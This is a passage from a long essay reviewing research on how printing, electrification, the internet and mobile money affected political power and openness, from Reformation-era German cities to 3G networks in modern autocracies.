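The link between Protestant printing and reform laws is also less certain than the link between competition and printing. The 2017 draft uses printers' deaths to estimate that doubling a city's Protestant output in 1517–1521 raised its chance of passing a reform law by about 15 percentage points. When the economists add more controls and compare only cities in the same area, roughly 210 kilometres across, the estimate falls to about 12 points and is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Few neighbouring cities differed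 enough in their printers' deaths to allow a precise comparison.

### Plague at the right moment

Plague also influenced which German cities changed their laws in the early 1500s. An outbreak weakened the local elite and made people want more public services. *Public Goods Institutions, Human Capital, and Growth* (Dittmar and Meisenzahl, 2018) compares similar cities, since plague often struck some in a region and missed others. Cities that had an outbreak were more likely to pass the new ordinances, even after allowing for how often plague usually struck them.

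Plague had been killing Germans for well over a century, but only the outbreaks of the early 1500s had this relationship with a city's later growth. Dittmar and Meisenzahl think this is because reformers now offered an alternative to the old order, and a weakened elite could not easily keep them out. This is what one would expect at a critical juncture. A forecaster could not have used openness scores from 1500 to predict which cities were about to have an outbreak, so the effect of the outbreaks would be part of the error in the equation for openness and technology.

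Plague could undermine the evidence from printers' deaths. If an outbreak killed a printer and also weakened the council, researchers might mistake the effect of the disease for an effect of competition. In their 2017 draft, Dittmar and Seabold describe printers' deaths and plague outbreaks as unrelated shocks.

Cities that passed the new laws attracted and trained more administrators, teachers and clergy at first, and later more people who succeeded in business. By 1800 they were significantly larger than cities without such laws. Many Protestant cities never passed one, and Dittmar and Meisenzahl conclude that the laws, rather than Protestantism itself, explain the growth. The laws came from popular movements that used a religious dispute to push for schools and poor relief, at first without help from councils, economic elites or princes.

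### What the princes took

The Reformation went differently where princes were in charge. Before 1517 the Catholic Church gave rulers legitimacy and demanded a great deal of land, tax exemptions and political influence in return. Protestant reformers needed protection and would accept much less. Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman (2018), in *Religious Competition and Reallocation*, found that secular rulers acquired enormous wealth from closed monasteries in both Catholic and Protestant territories, but more in Protestant ones.

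The economists used records of new buildings in more than 2,000 German towns to trace where the money went. Construction shifted from churches to palaces and administrative buildings. There was no similar shift towards schools and hospitals, or towards military buildings before 1600. Graduates of Protestant universities increasingly went into administration, and students moved from theology to law and the arts. Rulers gained the wealth and staff to govern more effectively.

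Several checks suggest that the Reformation caused this. Protestant and Catholic areas had followed similar trends before 1517. The results were almost the same in small towns, so a few rebellious cities cannot explain them. They also held in territories where the date of conversion depended on an unexpected change of ruler. Catholic areas near a Protestant border shifted more towards secular building than those farther away, as one would expect if rivalry between the churches let rulers bargain for better terms.

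Princes also had a great deal of control over whether their territory converted. Davide Cantoni's *Adopting a new religion* (2012) examines when each territory introduced the Reformation. Conversion was risky because the emperor might not tolerate it, but less risky if a powerful neighbour had already converted. He concludes that the princes' calculations mattered more than whether preachers or knowledge of the new faith had reached them. The Peace of Augsburg in 1555 then gave princes the formal power to choose their territory's religion, with exceptions for some cities.

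This complicates any claim that printing opened German society. Religious choice increased across the empire as a whole because there was now more than one church. But a prince who had taken over the monasteries no longer had to bargain with a powerful Church inside his own territory. His subjects might have gained a new form of worship while losing one of the few organisations able to restrain him. A researcher might therefore find that openness fell if they measured it by limits on rulers rather than by the number of competing churches.

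It also suggests that printing amplified existing political differences, alongside the levelling that Dittmar and Seabold found. Some citizens who could put pressure on their government won schools and better services, while princes insulated from that pressure built palaces.

### Can printing and Atlantic trade both be right?

Acemoglu and his colleagues found that Atlantic trade limited rulers most where they already faced limits, which is the opposite of the pattern among German printers. But the two cases are similar in that printing also helped merchants. In 2011 Dittmar found that cities with early presses later grew faster. The 2017 draft separates merchants' manuals, on subjects such as accounting, from other books and finds a robust link to city growth only for the manuals.

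Printers' deaths again help separate cause from effect. When a printer of merchants' manuals died, new competitors entered. Among people from the same city who turned 20 in that decade, about 0.7 more per city went on to notable careers outside the church and nobility. The average was 0.4 per city. The number of notable nobles and clergy did not clearly change. Printing, like trade, could therefore increase the actual power of people outside the ruling group.

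The two studies measure different things. The Atlantic study asks how a country's starting institutions changed the effect of *trade*. Every German city was exposed to Luther's ideas, so Dittmar and Seabold could ask only how a city's starting institutions changed the effect of *competition*. Their equation has roughly this form:

*legal change = a + k (autonomy) + m (competition) + n (autonomy × competition) + error*

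A negative *n* means that competition matters less in cities with more autonomy. This differs from a negative *d* in the equation for openness and technology, because *d* also depends on whether rulers allow competition. The Spanish and Portuguese crowns, for example, mostly did not allow it in overseas trade.

It may help to split the effect into two steps. A technology or resource first has to reach people who are independent of the ruler, and those people then have to change politics. The numbers below are invented:

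| Case | Chance that independent people control it | Political effect if they do | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade, limited monarch | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Trade, strong monarch | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Printing, free city | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Printing, city under a lord | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 |

In both the trade and printing cases, independent people have twice as much effect in the more closed place. Trade still produces amplification, because a strong monarch usually keeps such people out, but printing produces levelling, because light regulation let independent firms into both kinds of city. The Ottoman Empire would resemble the case of the strong monarch, because Muslim printers had a very low chance of being able to operate.

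This explanation plausibly reconciles the findings, but nobody has tested it. Researchers could first check whether German cities under lords had as many independent printers before 1517 as free cities of the same size. They could then compare countries where rulers granted printing monopolies, as the English crown did to the Stationers' Company, with countries where many firms competed. If closed places with many independent printers still changed less than open ones, the two-step explanation would be wrong.

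They would also need to measure the same political outcome in both cases. The Atlantic study scores limits on a country's ruler up to 1850, while the printing study counts city laws passed by 1554. A closer match for the German cities would be to record, before Luther and again several generations later, who could sit on the council and whether the lord needed its consent to raise taxes. The records of Europe's parliaments could provide a similar measure for whole countries. If competition among printers had changed church law in the lords' cities but not these council powers, its levelling effect would have been religious, and the Atlantic result would remain the better guide to political power.

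## Electrification: form of government and ownership as predictors

Whoever builds the first large electricity network is hard to challenge, because a competitor has to lay its own cables under the same streets. Printers faced more competition, and a sixteenth-century German city could have three of them. It therefore matters a great deal who owns and regulates an electricity network. Between about 1880 and 1940, democracies and dictatorships adopted much the same generators, motors and lamps, but the owners differed greatly. Ownership and regulation usually predicted who controlled the industry better than the form of government did, though the form of government mattered more for what workers and customers could do about that control.

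### Chicago, London and Berlin

In *Networks of power*, the historian Thomas Hughes (1983) compared how three cities built their electricity supply. His chapter titles describe the "dominance of technology" in Chicago, the "primacy of politics" in London and the "coordination" of the two in Berlin.

| City | Who owned supply | Main customers | Earlier institutions that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
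| Chicago | One private company, after it bought its rivals | Homes, shops, streetcars and factories | A council that let many companies compete, then a state regulator that protected the winner |
| London | Dozens of companies and local councils | Hotels, public buildings and wealthy homes | Divided local government, and councils' right to buy out companies |
| Berlin | One private company under contract to the city, which bought it in 1915 | Factories and tramways | One city government that could bargain for the whole centre |

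In Chicago, Samuel Insull, a former assistant to Thomas Edison, merged about twenty local companies into one. He understood that most of the cost of electricity came from the equipment. If a generator costs $1,000 a year, it adds 10 cents to the cost of each unit of electricity when customers buy 10,000 units a year, but only 5 cents when they buy 20,000. Insull therefore cut prices to attract households, and looked for streetcar companies and factories that would use his generators during the day.

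Insull's monopoly was not inevitable. *The electric city* (Platt, 1991) describes sharp competition until the 1910s between central stations and small plants that served a single building or block, and attributes the monopoly to business decisions, public policy and consumers' preferences. Insull campaigned for state regulation, under which officials would set his prices and protect him from competitors.

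London's local councils had much more control. An 1882 law let them supply electricity themselves, or buy out a private company after 21 years for no more than the value of its used equipment. Parliament extended the period to 42 years in 1888, but most networks still stopped at a council's boundary. When the government nationalised supply in 1948, the new London board took over the networks of 30 local authorities and 11 companies. One of these networks, Shoreditch's, covered about one square mile. According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system*, this patchwork held back London's industry while Chicago's output grew rapidly.

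The law was only part of the problem. A bubble in electrical shares also burst in 1882 and left British companies short of money for years. Some companies got round the law. One in Liverpool strung its cables over the roofs, because the council controlled only the streets. Investors' fear of a forced sale turned out to be exaggerated, since fourteen private companies that councils eventually bought had earned an average return of 11.1% a year.

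Chicago and Berlin both ended up with a few large power stations, while London had many small ones. In these cities, the concentration of the industry did not match how open each country was. Imperial Germany was much less open than Britain or the United States, and Berlin's richest taxpayers had far more weight in city elections than its workers. The division of powers between city, council and company explains the pattern better than the form of national government does. But three cities are a very small sample, and controlling an electricity company gives much less power than controlling a country.

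The early arrangements were also hard to undo. Hughes uses "technological momentum" to mean the inertia a large system acquires once engineers have trained for it, factories make its parts and banks have lent it money. Britain built a national grid after 1926, but London's local networks kept their separate owners for another two decades.

### The rise and fall of the American holding companies

In the 1920s, American holding companies, whose main assets were shares in other companies, bought local utilities across the country with surprisingly little money. Suppose a utility has assets of $100 million and has paid for $80 million of them with bonds and non-voting shares. Its voting shares are worth $20 million, so $10 million buys control. A holding company that owns only those shares, and raises its own money in the same proportions, has $2 million of voting shares, so control of it costs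 $1 million. With a second holding company on top, control of the whole structure costs $100,000. Some real structures had as many as eight companies between the top and the local utility.

By 1932, three groups controlled nearly half of the electricity generated in the United States, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Achieving Success Through Delay*. They were Insull's group, one belonging to the bank J.P. Morgan, and Electric Bond and Share.

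State regulators could not keep up with the utility holding companies. Insull chaired boards that controlled utilities in 32 states, and the encyclopedia entry *Public Utilities Holding Company Act* describes how these companies used their wealth to influence state governments and newspapers. A growing share of electricity also crossed state lines, where state commissions had no authority over it. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Federal vs. State Regulation in 1930* (1930) put this share at 9% in 1926 and about 15% in 1929.

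A forecaster who extended the trend in 1928 would have expected a few groups, or even one, to own nearly the whole industry by the late 1930s. Some investors already expected a single national holding company like the one that ran the telephones. The forecast would have looked right at first, because in May 1929 several large groups pooled their interests in a giant new company, Commonwealth & Southern, as Time magazine reported.

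After the stock market crash, the pyramids of utility holding companies collapsed. Fifty-three holding companies with $1.7 billion of securities went into bankruptcy or receivership, and 23 others missed interest payments. Franklin Roosevelt attacked Insull by name in his 1932 presidential campaign. In 1935 Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act, which required holding companies to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Karst's *Public Utility Holding Company Act 49 Stat. 803 (1935)*, the SEC could confine a company to one region, and a "death sentence" clause let the SEC dissolve companies that served no efficient local purpose. The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958.

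The forecaster could have seen some of this coming, though not from a graph of market shares. The holding companies had grown fast by borrowing, and their debts made them fragile. In the example above, a 20% fall in the value of the local utility wipes out its voting shares, and with them everything that the holding companies own. The Federal Trade Commission had also begun an inquiry in 1928, which eventually filled 84 volumes.

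### Did democracy make the reversal possible?

The companies had a great deal of actual power, and they lobbied so hard that the House of Representatives voted against the strictest version of the "death sentence" provision and Congress passed a compromise. Senate investigators found that utilities had sent Congress thousands of telegrams in the names of people who had not agreed to sign them. After the law passed, more than a hundred companies sued in thirteen federal courts.

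The government won partly through patience and luck. The Supreme Court had struck down milder regulations, so the SEC delayed its test case in the hope that a hostile judge would retire. The court ruled for the government in 1938 with only one dissent, after Roosevelt had appointed two new justices and another had become more favourable to regulation.

Competitive elections and an independent inquiry gave the public ways to act against the companies, and the law probably could not have passed without them. But the United States had the same institutions throughout the 1920s, while the industry grew more concentrated. Politicians used them only after a depression and the ruin of many small investors. A forecaster who knew only that the country was democratic might have predicted that a reversal was possible, but not that it would happen in 1935.

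Germany's Nazi government also passed an energy law in 1935, which increased state supervision and protected the existing regional monopolies from competition. Britain, a democracy, went further than the United States and nationalised the industry in 1948. Democracies therefore chose different kinds of owner, but in both Britain and the United States the elected government was able to take control away from the existing owners.

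American customers still bought their electricity from a local monopoly after 1935, but farmers gained more than other customers. Private companies had found it unprofitable to run lines to scattered houses, and at the end of 1934 only 12.1% of farms had electricity, with less than 1% in Mississippi. From 1935 the Rural Electrification Administration, a federal agency, lent money at low interest, mostly to cooperatives whose customers, many of them farmers, owned the network and elected the board. *Who Gets Public Goods?* (Min 2008) reports that four in ten farms had electricity by 1943 and nine in ten a decade later. Groups that already held power still benefited more. Norris, the model town that the government built beside its first big dam in Tennessee, admitted only white residents.

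### The state as owner

The Soviet government adopted a national electrification plan in 1920, known as GOELRO after the commission that wrote it. Lenin defined communism as Soviet power plus the electrification of the whole country, and he hoped electricity would end the division between town and countryside. The state owned the power stations and the factories that used their electricity, and it put heavy industry first. Just before the Second World War, only about one collective farm in twenty-five had electricity. The countryside got electricity later, without any cooperatives or private companies that could have become independent of the government.

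Russia had a closed government both before and after electrification, so persistence describes the case well. But the Soviet Union combined dictatorship with state ownership, so the case cannot separate their effects. Sweden is a useful comparison because its government was the first in the world to run power stations commercially, but its workers could form unions and strike. However, Swedish factories and farms remained largely in private hands, so the two countries differed in workplace ownership as well as politics.

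### Why electricity led to strikes in Sweden

*More Power to the People* (Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo, 2021) uses data on 2,470 Swedish parishes (small local districts) to test whether electricity caused labour conflict. The share of parishes connected to a grid rose from less than 5% in 1906 to more than 40% by 1916.

Growing industrial towns might both get electricity early and have more strikes, so the economists relied on a decision that had little to do with local conditions. The state built large hydroelectric stations at Olidan in the west and Älvkarleby in the east, where there were big waterfalls, and planned a main line between them. Parishes that happened to lie along the route could connect cheaply. The economists compared the change in strikes in 192 of these parishes with the change elsewhere. They got similar results when they used distance from the power stations as an instrument,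 as Rubin did with distance from Mainz.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of access to the line |
|---|---|
| All strikes | 11% more |
| Strikes for higher wages | nearly 10% more |
| Strikes against wage cuts or layoffs | 3% more |
| Workers on strike | 42% more |
| Size of the labour force | 11% larger |
| Share of people in agriculture | 2.3 percentage points lower |

The 11% effect means roughly 0.15 extra strikes per parish over four years, a 50% increase on the average of 0.3. The percentage looks smaller because the economists measured the change in one plus the number of strikes, since most parishes had none in a typical four-year period. Strikes had shown no sign of rising in the parishes on the line before they were connected.

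In three decades of records, Molinder and colleagues found only two strikes that might have aimed to block new technology. They explain the rest by the demand for labour. Electric motors let firms expand and open in new places, which created jobs, especially for workers with medium skills. Workers risked less by striking when they could easily find another job, and employers lost more because a stoppage left expensive equipment idle. Suppose a workshop earned 100 crowns a day before it bought electric motors and 200 afterwards. A ten-day strike would cost it 2,000 crowns instead of 1,000, so a pay rise that cost 1,500 would become worth granting.

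The pattern across parishes fits this explanation. Electricity increased strikes in places that were already industrial, but not elsewhere. Farm workers, whose jobs the motors could replace, did not strike significantly more. Earlier research on England in the 1830s found that threshing machines caused riots, particularly where labourers had few other jobs available. New machines strengthened Swedish factory workers' position because employers needed more workers, so it matters whether AI raises or lowers the demand for labour.

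Some of the evidence is less clear. Parishes that got electricity from other lines showed no increase in strikes, and it is not obvious why. When the economists looked at industry and services alone, they could not statistically separate strikes over higher pay from defensive ones. Strikes could also fail, as a general strike of more than 300,000 workers did in 1909, leaving many unions weaker for years. Parliament extended the vote to most men that year and to women a decade later, but the study does not cover whether electrified parishes pushed harder for the vote.

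The Swedish result is a form of amplification, because workers gained bargaining power where industry was already strong. A national openness score could not have predicted where this happened, because every parish had the same national government.

### Who has light at night?

The political scientist Brian Min compared electrification in democracies and dictatorships that were still building their networks in recent decades. To avoid relying on official statistics, he used satellite photographs taken in the evening. Scientists combine the cloudless images from each year and remove fires and other brief lights. Min laid the result over a population map divided into squares about one kilometre wide. If at least 100 people lived in a square and the satellite detected no light, he counted them as living without electricity. By this measure, 1.1 billion people, or 18% of the world's population,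 had no electricity in 2003.

Power lines take decades to build, so Min compared countries by how many years they had been democratic since 1946. After adjusting for income, population density, civil wars and other differences, he estimated that countries democratic for the whole period supplied electricity to about 15% more of their people than countries that had never been democratic.

China and India are a weaker counterexample than they appear in official figures, which showed 57% of Indians and fewer than 2% of Chinese without electricity. In satellite images, the shares of people living in darkness were much closer. The University of Michigan's *Democracy provides more electricity to world citizens*, a summary of Min's 2015 book, reports that a quarter of China's people lived in areas with no stable light. It also reports that more villages in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh had a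 steady supply in election years, as one would expect if politicians were using electricity to win votes.

It is less clear that democracy helps the very poor. In 2008 Min divided each country's population into quarters by local infant mortality, a common measure of poverty, and found only a small advantage for the worst-off quarter in democracies. The 2015 summary, however, describes the benefit as especially large in poor rural areas. But Min (2015) points out in *Lighting the Poor* that poor people pay little tax and take less part in politics, so even elected leaders may neglect them. *Democracy and Light* (2015), another chapter of his book, notes that more than half of the 1.3 billion people without electricity lived in democracies. That does not contradict his main result, because India is a democracy with a huge population.

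A village with a few indoor bulbs can also be too dim for a satellite to detect, and a gas flare at an oil well can look like a town. Democracies may also differ from dictatorships in ways that Min did not measure. *In Light of Democracy and Corruption* (Boräng, Jagers and Povitkina, 2021) revisited his result and found that a longer experience of democracy was associated with wider electricity supply only where corruption was low. Elections may give politicians a reason to promise electricity, but supplying it still requires honest and competent officials.

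A dictator can connect a village to the grid without giving anyone in it a say, so wider supply doesn't show that people gained power. Brown and Mobarak come closer to measuring political influence in *The Transforming Power of Democracy*, because they looked at how countries divided electricity between industry, farms and homes. In poorer countries, democratisation raised the share that went to households relative to industry. Although households usually have less money per person than factory owners, they have many more votes.

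## The internet: what happened in democracies and in autocracies

The internet, like electricity, reaches most people through a network that a company or the state owns. But people can also use it to publish, organise and read things that the owner dislikes. From the late 1990s, this led some people to predict that the internet would help people in dictatorships free themselves, and others to predict that it would help rulers control them. Neither prediction closely matches what happened to political institutions. Public opinion and protest changed more, although researchers disagree about how much censorship limited these changes.

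### Liberation or repression?

Optimists called the internet a "liberation technology" because they expected it to let people in dictatorships read foreign news and independent reporting that censors kept off television. It would also let people contact each other directly, find out how many others disliked the government, and agree on a time and place to protest.

Pessimists thought rulers could turn these uses against their opponents, and *Empowering activists or autocrats?* (Rød and Weidmann, 2015) describes how. In countries such as Belarus and Iran, state-run companies provide internet access, so they can block websites and record who tries to visit them. A notice that a site is blocked also warns the visitor that someone may be watching. Rulers may benefit even when few people are online, because the first users tend to be educated city-dwellers, the group most likely to produce political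 rivals. The OpenNet Initiative, which studied internet filtering, found political or social censorship in 28 of the 34 autocracies it investigated. In 2014, protesters in Ukraine received a text message that began, "Dear subscriber, you are registered as a participant in a mass disturbance".

In the equation for openness and technology, the optimists expected *c* to be positive among autocracies and the pessimists expected it to be negative.

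### Which dictators connected their countries?

Governments can choose whether to connect their citizens to the internet, so Rød and Weidmann first examined which autocracies did. They used about a thousand yearly observations from 81 autocracies between 1993 and 2010. They measured press censorship with the 0 to 100 scores that Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, gives each country. If dictators had feared the internet, those who censored the press most should have been the slowest to expand it.

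Instead, countries with censorship scores 10 points higher had about 0.3 percentage points more of their population online the next year, after adjusting for income, trade, civil war and other differences. This gap is small, but on average only about 5% of people in these countries were online, and people who go online usually stay online. If the 10-point difference in censorship lasted a decade, the equation implies the gap would reach about 4 percentage points.

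The equation compares each country with its own past. It shows that access grew faster after censorship had tightened, but not that the harshest dictatorships had the most internet users. Turkmenistan, one of the most closed countries in the world, was still in the less connected half of autocracies in 2006–10. Censorship and access could have risen together for some unrelated reason. To guard against this, the two political scientists also predicted yearly changes in access instead of its level, and got a similar result. They found no sign that greater access led to more censorship.

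Saudi Arabia shows why a strict regime might want the internet. Rød explained in Good Authority that the monarchy delayed public access until its censorship system was ready, then sent all traffic through one government-controlled gateway. More than 60% of Saudis later went online. The monarchy seems to have preferred a controlled internet to either a ban or free use, much as the sultans did with printing when they eventually licensed a Muslim printer.

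### Did access lead to democracy?

Rød and Weidmann then tested whether internet use affected an autocracy's chance of moving towards democracy, as measured by Polity, a dataset that scores political systems from −10 to 10. They found no clear effect, but the estimate is imprecise. With 10 percentage points more of the population online, the estimated odds of such a move are about 0.92 times as high (95% confidence interval roughly 0.6 to 1.4). This is evidence against a dramatic effect, but a moderate one in either direction remains possible. The range is much wider for full transitions to democracy, which were rarer.

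Social media spread late in this period, so the researchers looked separately at the years from 2006 to 2010. They divided the autocracies by whether their internet use was above or below the median, and counted the years in which each country's score changed:

| Internet use | Moves towards democracy | Moves towards autocracy | Years without change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the median | 11, in 9 countries | 0 | 136 |
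| Above the median | 7, in 5 countries | 8, in 6 countries | 129 |

Only the better-connected countries became more autocratic. Rød rightly called this result tentative. Kyrgyzstan accounts for 4 of the 15 changes in the better-connected group, two towards democracy and two towards autocracy. The table is also not adjusted for other differences between the groups. Nepal, for example, moved towards democracy in 2006 as its civil war ended, and it might well have done so even with many more internet users.

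Selective adoption makes the lack of an average effect hard to interpret. Suppose the internet raises the yearly chance of democratic change by 2 percentage points where the government cannot control it, and lowers that chance by 1 point where the government can. If two-thirds of the expansion happens in countries where the government can control it, the average effect is 2 × ⅓ − 1 × ⅔ = 0, even though each prediction is right in some countries.

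Rulers who felt secure may also have been more willing to expand access. Their countries would have stayed autocratic anyway, so comparing them with less connected countries would make the internet look less liberating than it was. Some earlier studies had the opposite bias, because they found that countries with more internet users had better political institutions, but democracies had adopted the internet faster to begin with.

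### Two studies of protest that disagree

It may be better to look for the internet's effect on protests than on democratization, because whether protests lead to democracy depends on many other things. In *Challenging Information Scarcity* (2018), Ruijgrok uses the example of Egypt, where social media may have helped bring people onto the streets in 2011, but what followed depended more on the army, foreign governments and the country's new politicians.

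*The Internet and Political Protest in Autocracies* (Weidmann and Rød, 2019) and the article *From the Web to the Streets* (Ruijgrok, 2017) nonetheless reached opposite conclusions about protest. Both are large studies, and the first is by the two political scientists who studied access.

| | Weidmann and Rød | Ruijgrok |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 1,564 cities in 61 autocracies | More than 130 countries, including democracies |
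| Years | 2005–2012 | 1990–2013 |
| Measure of internet use | Internet addresses active in a city | Share of a country's people online |
| Measure of protest | Whether and when protests occurred in a city | Number of protests in a country each year |
| Result | Fewer protests where internet use was higher | More protests in autocracies as internet use rose, but not in democracies |

In Ruijgrok's main estimate for autocracies, the expected number of protests roughly doubles when internet use rises by 10 percentage points. With an adjustment for the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia in late 2010, the increase is only a little over a third. The adjustment may remove too much, because it applies only to Arab countries that had at least one protest that year and so depends partly on the outcome. But a second protest database, covering mainly Africa and Central America,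 showed no clear effect within autocracies.

Much of the disagreement could come from differences in what researchers count. Pickering notes in a review of Weidmann and Rød's book that the internet made protests less likely to begin but helped to sustain them and spread them to other cities. Suppose that without the internet, 10 protests begin in a country each year and none spreads. With it, only 6 begin, but each spreads to one other city, for a total of 12. A researcher who studies how often protests begin will find a 40% fall, while one who counts all protests will find a 20% rise.

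This also fits what officials and protesters can do at each stage. Before a protest, officials can watch known activists and remove calls to assemble. Once thousands of people are filming in the streets, officials find it much harder to keep the news from reaching other towns.

The measures of internet use differ too. Kuznetsova and Tolbert (2023), in *Modelling temporal dynamics*, point out that internet addresses measure the available infrastructure, not how many people use it. In a poor city, one connection in an internet café may serve dozens of people. Ruijgrok's protest counts come from foreign newspapers, which may hear about more protests once people can post videos of them, even if the number of protests stays the same. Ruijgrok partly addresses this with surveys in eight autocracies, where internet users were more likely to report having protested. But people may not admit to protesting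 if they suspect the interviewer works for the government.

The period studied is a less convincing explanation. Kuznetsova and Tolbert extended the country data to 2020 and found that rising internet use was associated with more protests in non-democracies between 1990 and 2010, but not afterwards. They think governments learned to control the technology. However, six of the eight years that Weidmann and Rød studied came before the change. Ruijgrok's data include the 1990s, when few governments had good filters, but Ruijgrok tested whether the effect changed over time and found no evidence of this.

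The later decline also depends on the measure. After 2010, autocracies with more mobile phone subscriptions still had slightly more protests. Protesters carry phones in the street, so this measure may better reflect how people organise, although it also counts phones that cannot browse the internet.

### Mobile internet and trust in government

The strongest evidence on public opinion comes from *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019). It combines surveys of about 840,000 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries, conducted from 2008 to 2017, with maps of 3G coverage. 3G networks were the first mobile networks that let people browse freely and watch videos on their phones. The paper compares how opinion changed in regions that gained 3G early and late, so permanent differences between regions could not explain the results.

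Over the decade, the average region gained 3G coverage for 39% of its people. This reduced confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%. The share of people who thought their government was corrupt rose by 1.4 points, from 77%.

Phone companies might have expanded first in regions where opinion was about to change anyway, so the economists used lightning as an instrument, much as Rubin used distance from Mainz. Lightning causes power surges that damage equipment, so companies in poorer countries built networks more slowly where storms were frequent. The lightning estimates also showed a fall in approval, about two and a half times as large as in simple comparisons in the same countries. In those countries, a decade of 3G expansion lowered the government's approval as much as a rise of 4.6 percentage points in unemployment.

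Two other checks suggest that online information was responsible. Older 2G networks, which allowed calls and texts but little browsing, did not reduce approval. 3G also did not change people's confidence in the local police, whom they could judge without the internet. Earlier research had found that 2G helped people in Africa protest during economic downturns. Guriev and colleagues see no contradiction, because a committed minority can organise by text message, while most people may need easier access to news before they change their minds.

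The effect of 3G also depended on what people learned about their government. In the eight least corrupt countries, which included Denmark, Japan and the United Kingdom, 3G increased approval of the government. Elsewhere it made real scandals more visible. When the economists' measure of actual corruption rose by a typical amount, the share of people who believed their government was clean fell by 2.9 percentage points in regions with full 3G coverage. It fell by only 0.4 points in regions without 3G, too little to distinguish from zero.

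Lower trust also affected elections. The economists studied 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies between 2007 and 2018. In an average region, the expansion of 3G reduced the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Populists in government also lost votes. Some people stopped voting, but this does not explain the whole shift. Better information about corruption cannot fully explain it either, because that should have helped other opposition parties too.

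### How well does censorship work?

Guriev and colleagues found that 3G had no effect on approval where governments censored the internet, even though 3G still brought more people online there. Approval fell most where the government controlled newspapers and television but left the internet open. People in those countries had few other sources of independent news.

This is a problem for forecasts based on a single openness score. Every country in the study that censored the internet also censored the press more than average. A general score might therefore rate two closed countries about the same, although mobile internet would seriously damage one government's reputation but not the other's.

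Other researchers found that censorship made less difference. *Illusion of control* reports that internet use increased hostility to the government in 21 autocracies between 2010 and 2015, and that strict controls did not weaken the effect. Kuznetsova and Tolbert found that direct censorship did little to reduce the effect of internet access on protests, perhaps because people got around it with tools such as virtual private networks. They suggest that propaganda and distraction worked better for governments, but they did not test this.

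The findings may differ partly because the researchers compared different groups. People who go online in a strictly censored country may be younger, better educated or already more critical, so their hostility to the government could be why they use the internet, rather than a result of using it. Comparing regions as they gain coverage largely avoids this problem, so it gives stronger evidence of what caused the change in approval. But the regional study can miss people who are afraid to criticise the government in a survey, especially if they think officials monitor their phones. Its finding of no effect under censorship may therefore partly reflect fear, and does not establish that people in censored countries were content.

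Shutting down the internet, the most drastic form of censorship, may backfire. Schiller's *Disconnecting Dissent* compared districts and found that shutdowns increased riots. A filter can hide a political message without most people noticing, but a shutdown also stops them from working, shopping and contacting their families, so everyone knows the government has acted.

Ruijgrok found that, among autocracies, rising internet use clearly increased protests only in those that allowed some freedoms. In the least free, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero after adjusting for the Arab Spring. Ruijgrok could not attribute this to online censorship, because the test of that had only 66 observations. People in the harshest dictatorships may read the same criticism and still decide that protesting is too dangerous.

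### Established and new democracies

A 2023 review of 496 articles on digital media and democracy linked these media to more political participation and better access to information, but also to lower trust, greater polarisation and more support for populists. The benefits appeared often in autocracies and new democracies, while the harms were more pronounced in established democracies.

People in established democracies may have had less to gain because they already had independent news and legal ways to organise. But the contrast may also come from what researchers chose to study. Many articles on polarisation and online hate concern the United States and Europe, and few researchers have examined such harms in autocracies. The review included no study that established the effect of digital media on participation in the autocracies of Africa or the Middle East.

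Falling trust in a government may weaken a democracy, but in a dictatorship it may be a step towards replacing the dictator. Some effects also differed within countries. In Russia, social media increased xenophobic violence only where nationalist feeling was already strong, much as Nazi radio propaganda was most effective in places with a history of antisemitism.

Xia, Ye and Debnath (2025), in *A Comment on "A Systematic Review of Worldwide Causal and Correlational Evidence"*, repeated the review and added 110 articles published up to March 2024. They found a few minor coding errors but reproduced the review's main claims. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The evidence is piling up*, it remains unclear how much digital media increase people's knowledge or openness to other views.

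The replication makes it unlikely that the original team misread the literature. It is much weaker evidence that digital media caused these changes, because most of the articles report only correlations, and reviewing them again would not correct a mistake that many of them share. Only 24 articles in the original review tried to establish causes, although most of those found results in the same direction as the rest.

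### Persistence, amplification or levelling?

For political institutions, the evidence fits persistence best, at least among autocracies up to 2010, although Rød and Weidmann's estimates do not rule out a moderate effect. Their study cannot show amplification because it compared autocracies only with each other. Only the better-connected ones became more closed in 2006–10, but showing amplification would also require evidence that the internet left democracies unharmed or made them more open.

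The internet's effect on attitudes is closer to levelling. Mobile internet reduced approval of the government most where the government controlled the traditional media but did not censor the internet. This matches the two-step explanation for printing. An autocracy that controls the press but leaves the internet open resembles a German city under a lord, where independent printers could still work, while one that also censors the internet resembles the Ottoman Empire.

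Protest fits neither amplification nor levelling, because Ruijgrok found the clearest effect in the middle of the openness range. Suppose the internet adds two protests a year in a country that scores 4 for openness, and none in countries that score 0 or 8. The equation for openness and technology can only fit a straight line to these effects, and the best-fitting line is flat. Researchers using it to study protests would therefore estimate *d* as zero and wrongly conclude that a country's starting openness made no difference. They can avoid this by estimating the effect separately for democracies, milder autocracies and the most closed autocracies.

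A change in public opinion is more likely to change who governs if people have a formal way to act on it, such as an election. In Malaysia, one coalition had governed since 1957 and controlled the traditional media directly or indirectly. Between 1998 and 2016, the share of people online rose from 3% to almost 80%, and activists told Ruijgrok that independent news had turned many voters against the government. The coalition jailed the opposition's leader and manipulated the electoral system, but it still held elections and lost the one in 2018. Egyptians forced their president out through protests in 2011, but the army took power in a coup two years later.

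## Mobile money: regulators, dominant firms and the state

Mobile money lets people keep a balance on a phone account and send it by text message, without a bank account. They pay in by handing cash to an agent, usually a shopkeeper, and the recipient can collect cash from another agent. Storchi (2026), in *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026*, counts 2.3 billion registered accounts worldwide, 593 million of them used in a typical month.

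The political effects of mobile money are much less studied than its economic effects, which already had a sizeable literature when Aron (2017) surveyed them. Yet whoever runs the accounts can see who paid whom and can stop a payment, a kind of control over individuals that the owner of a printing press or a radio transmitter never had.

### Who controlled it first

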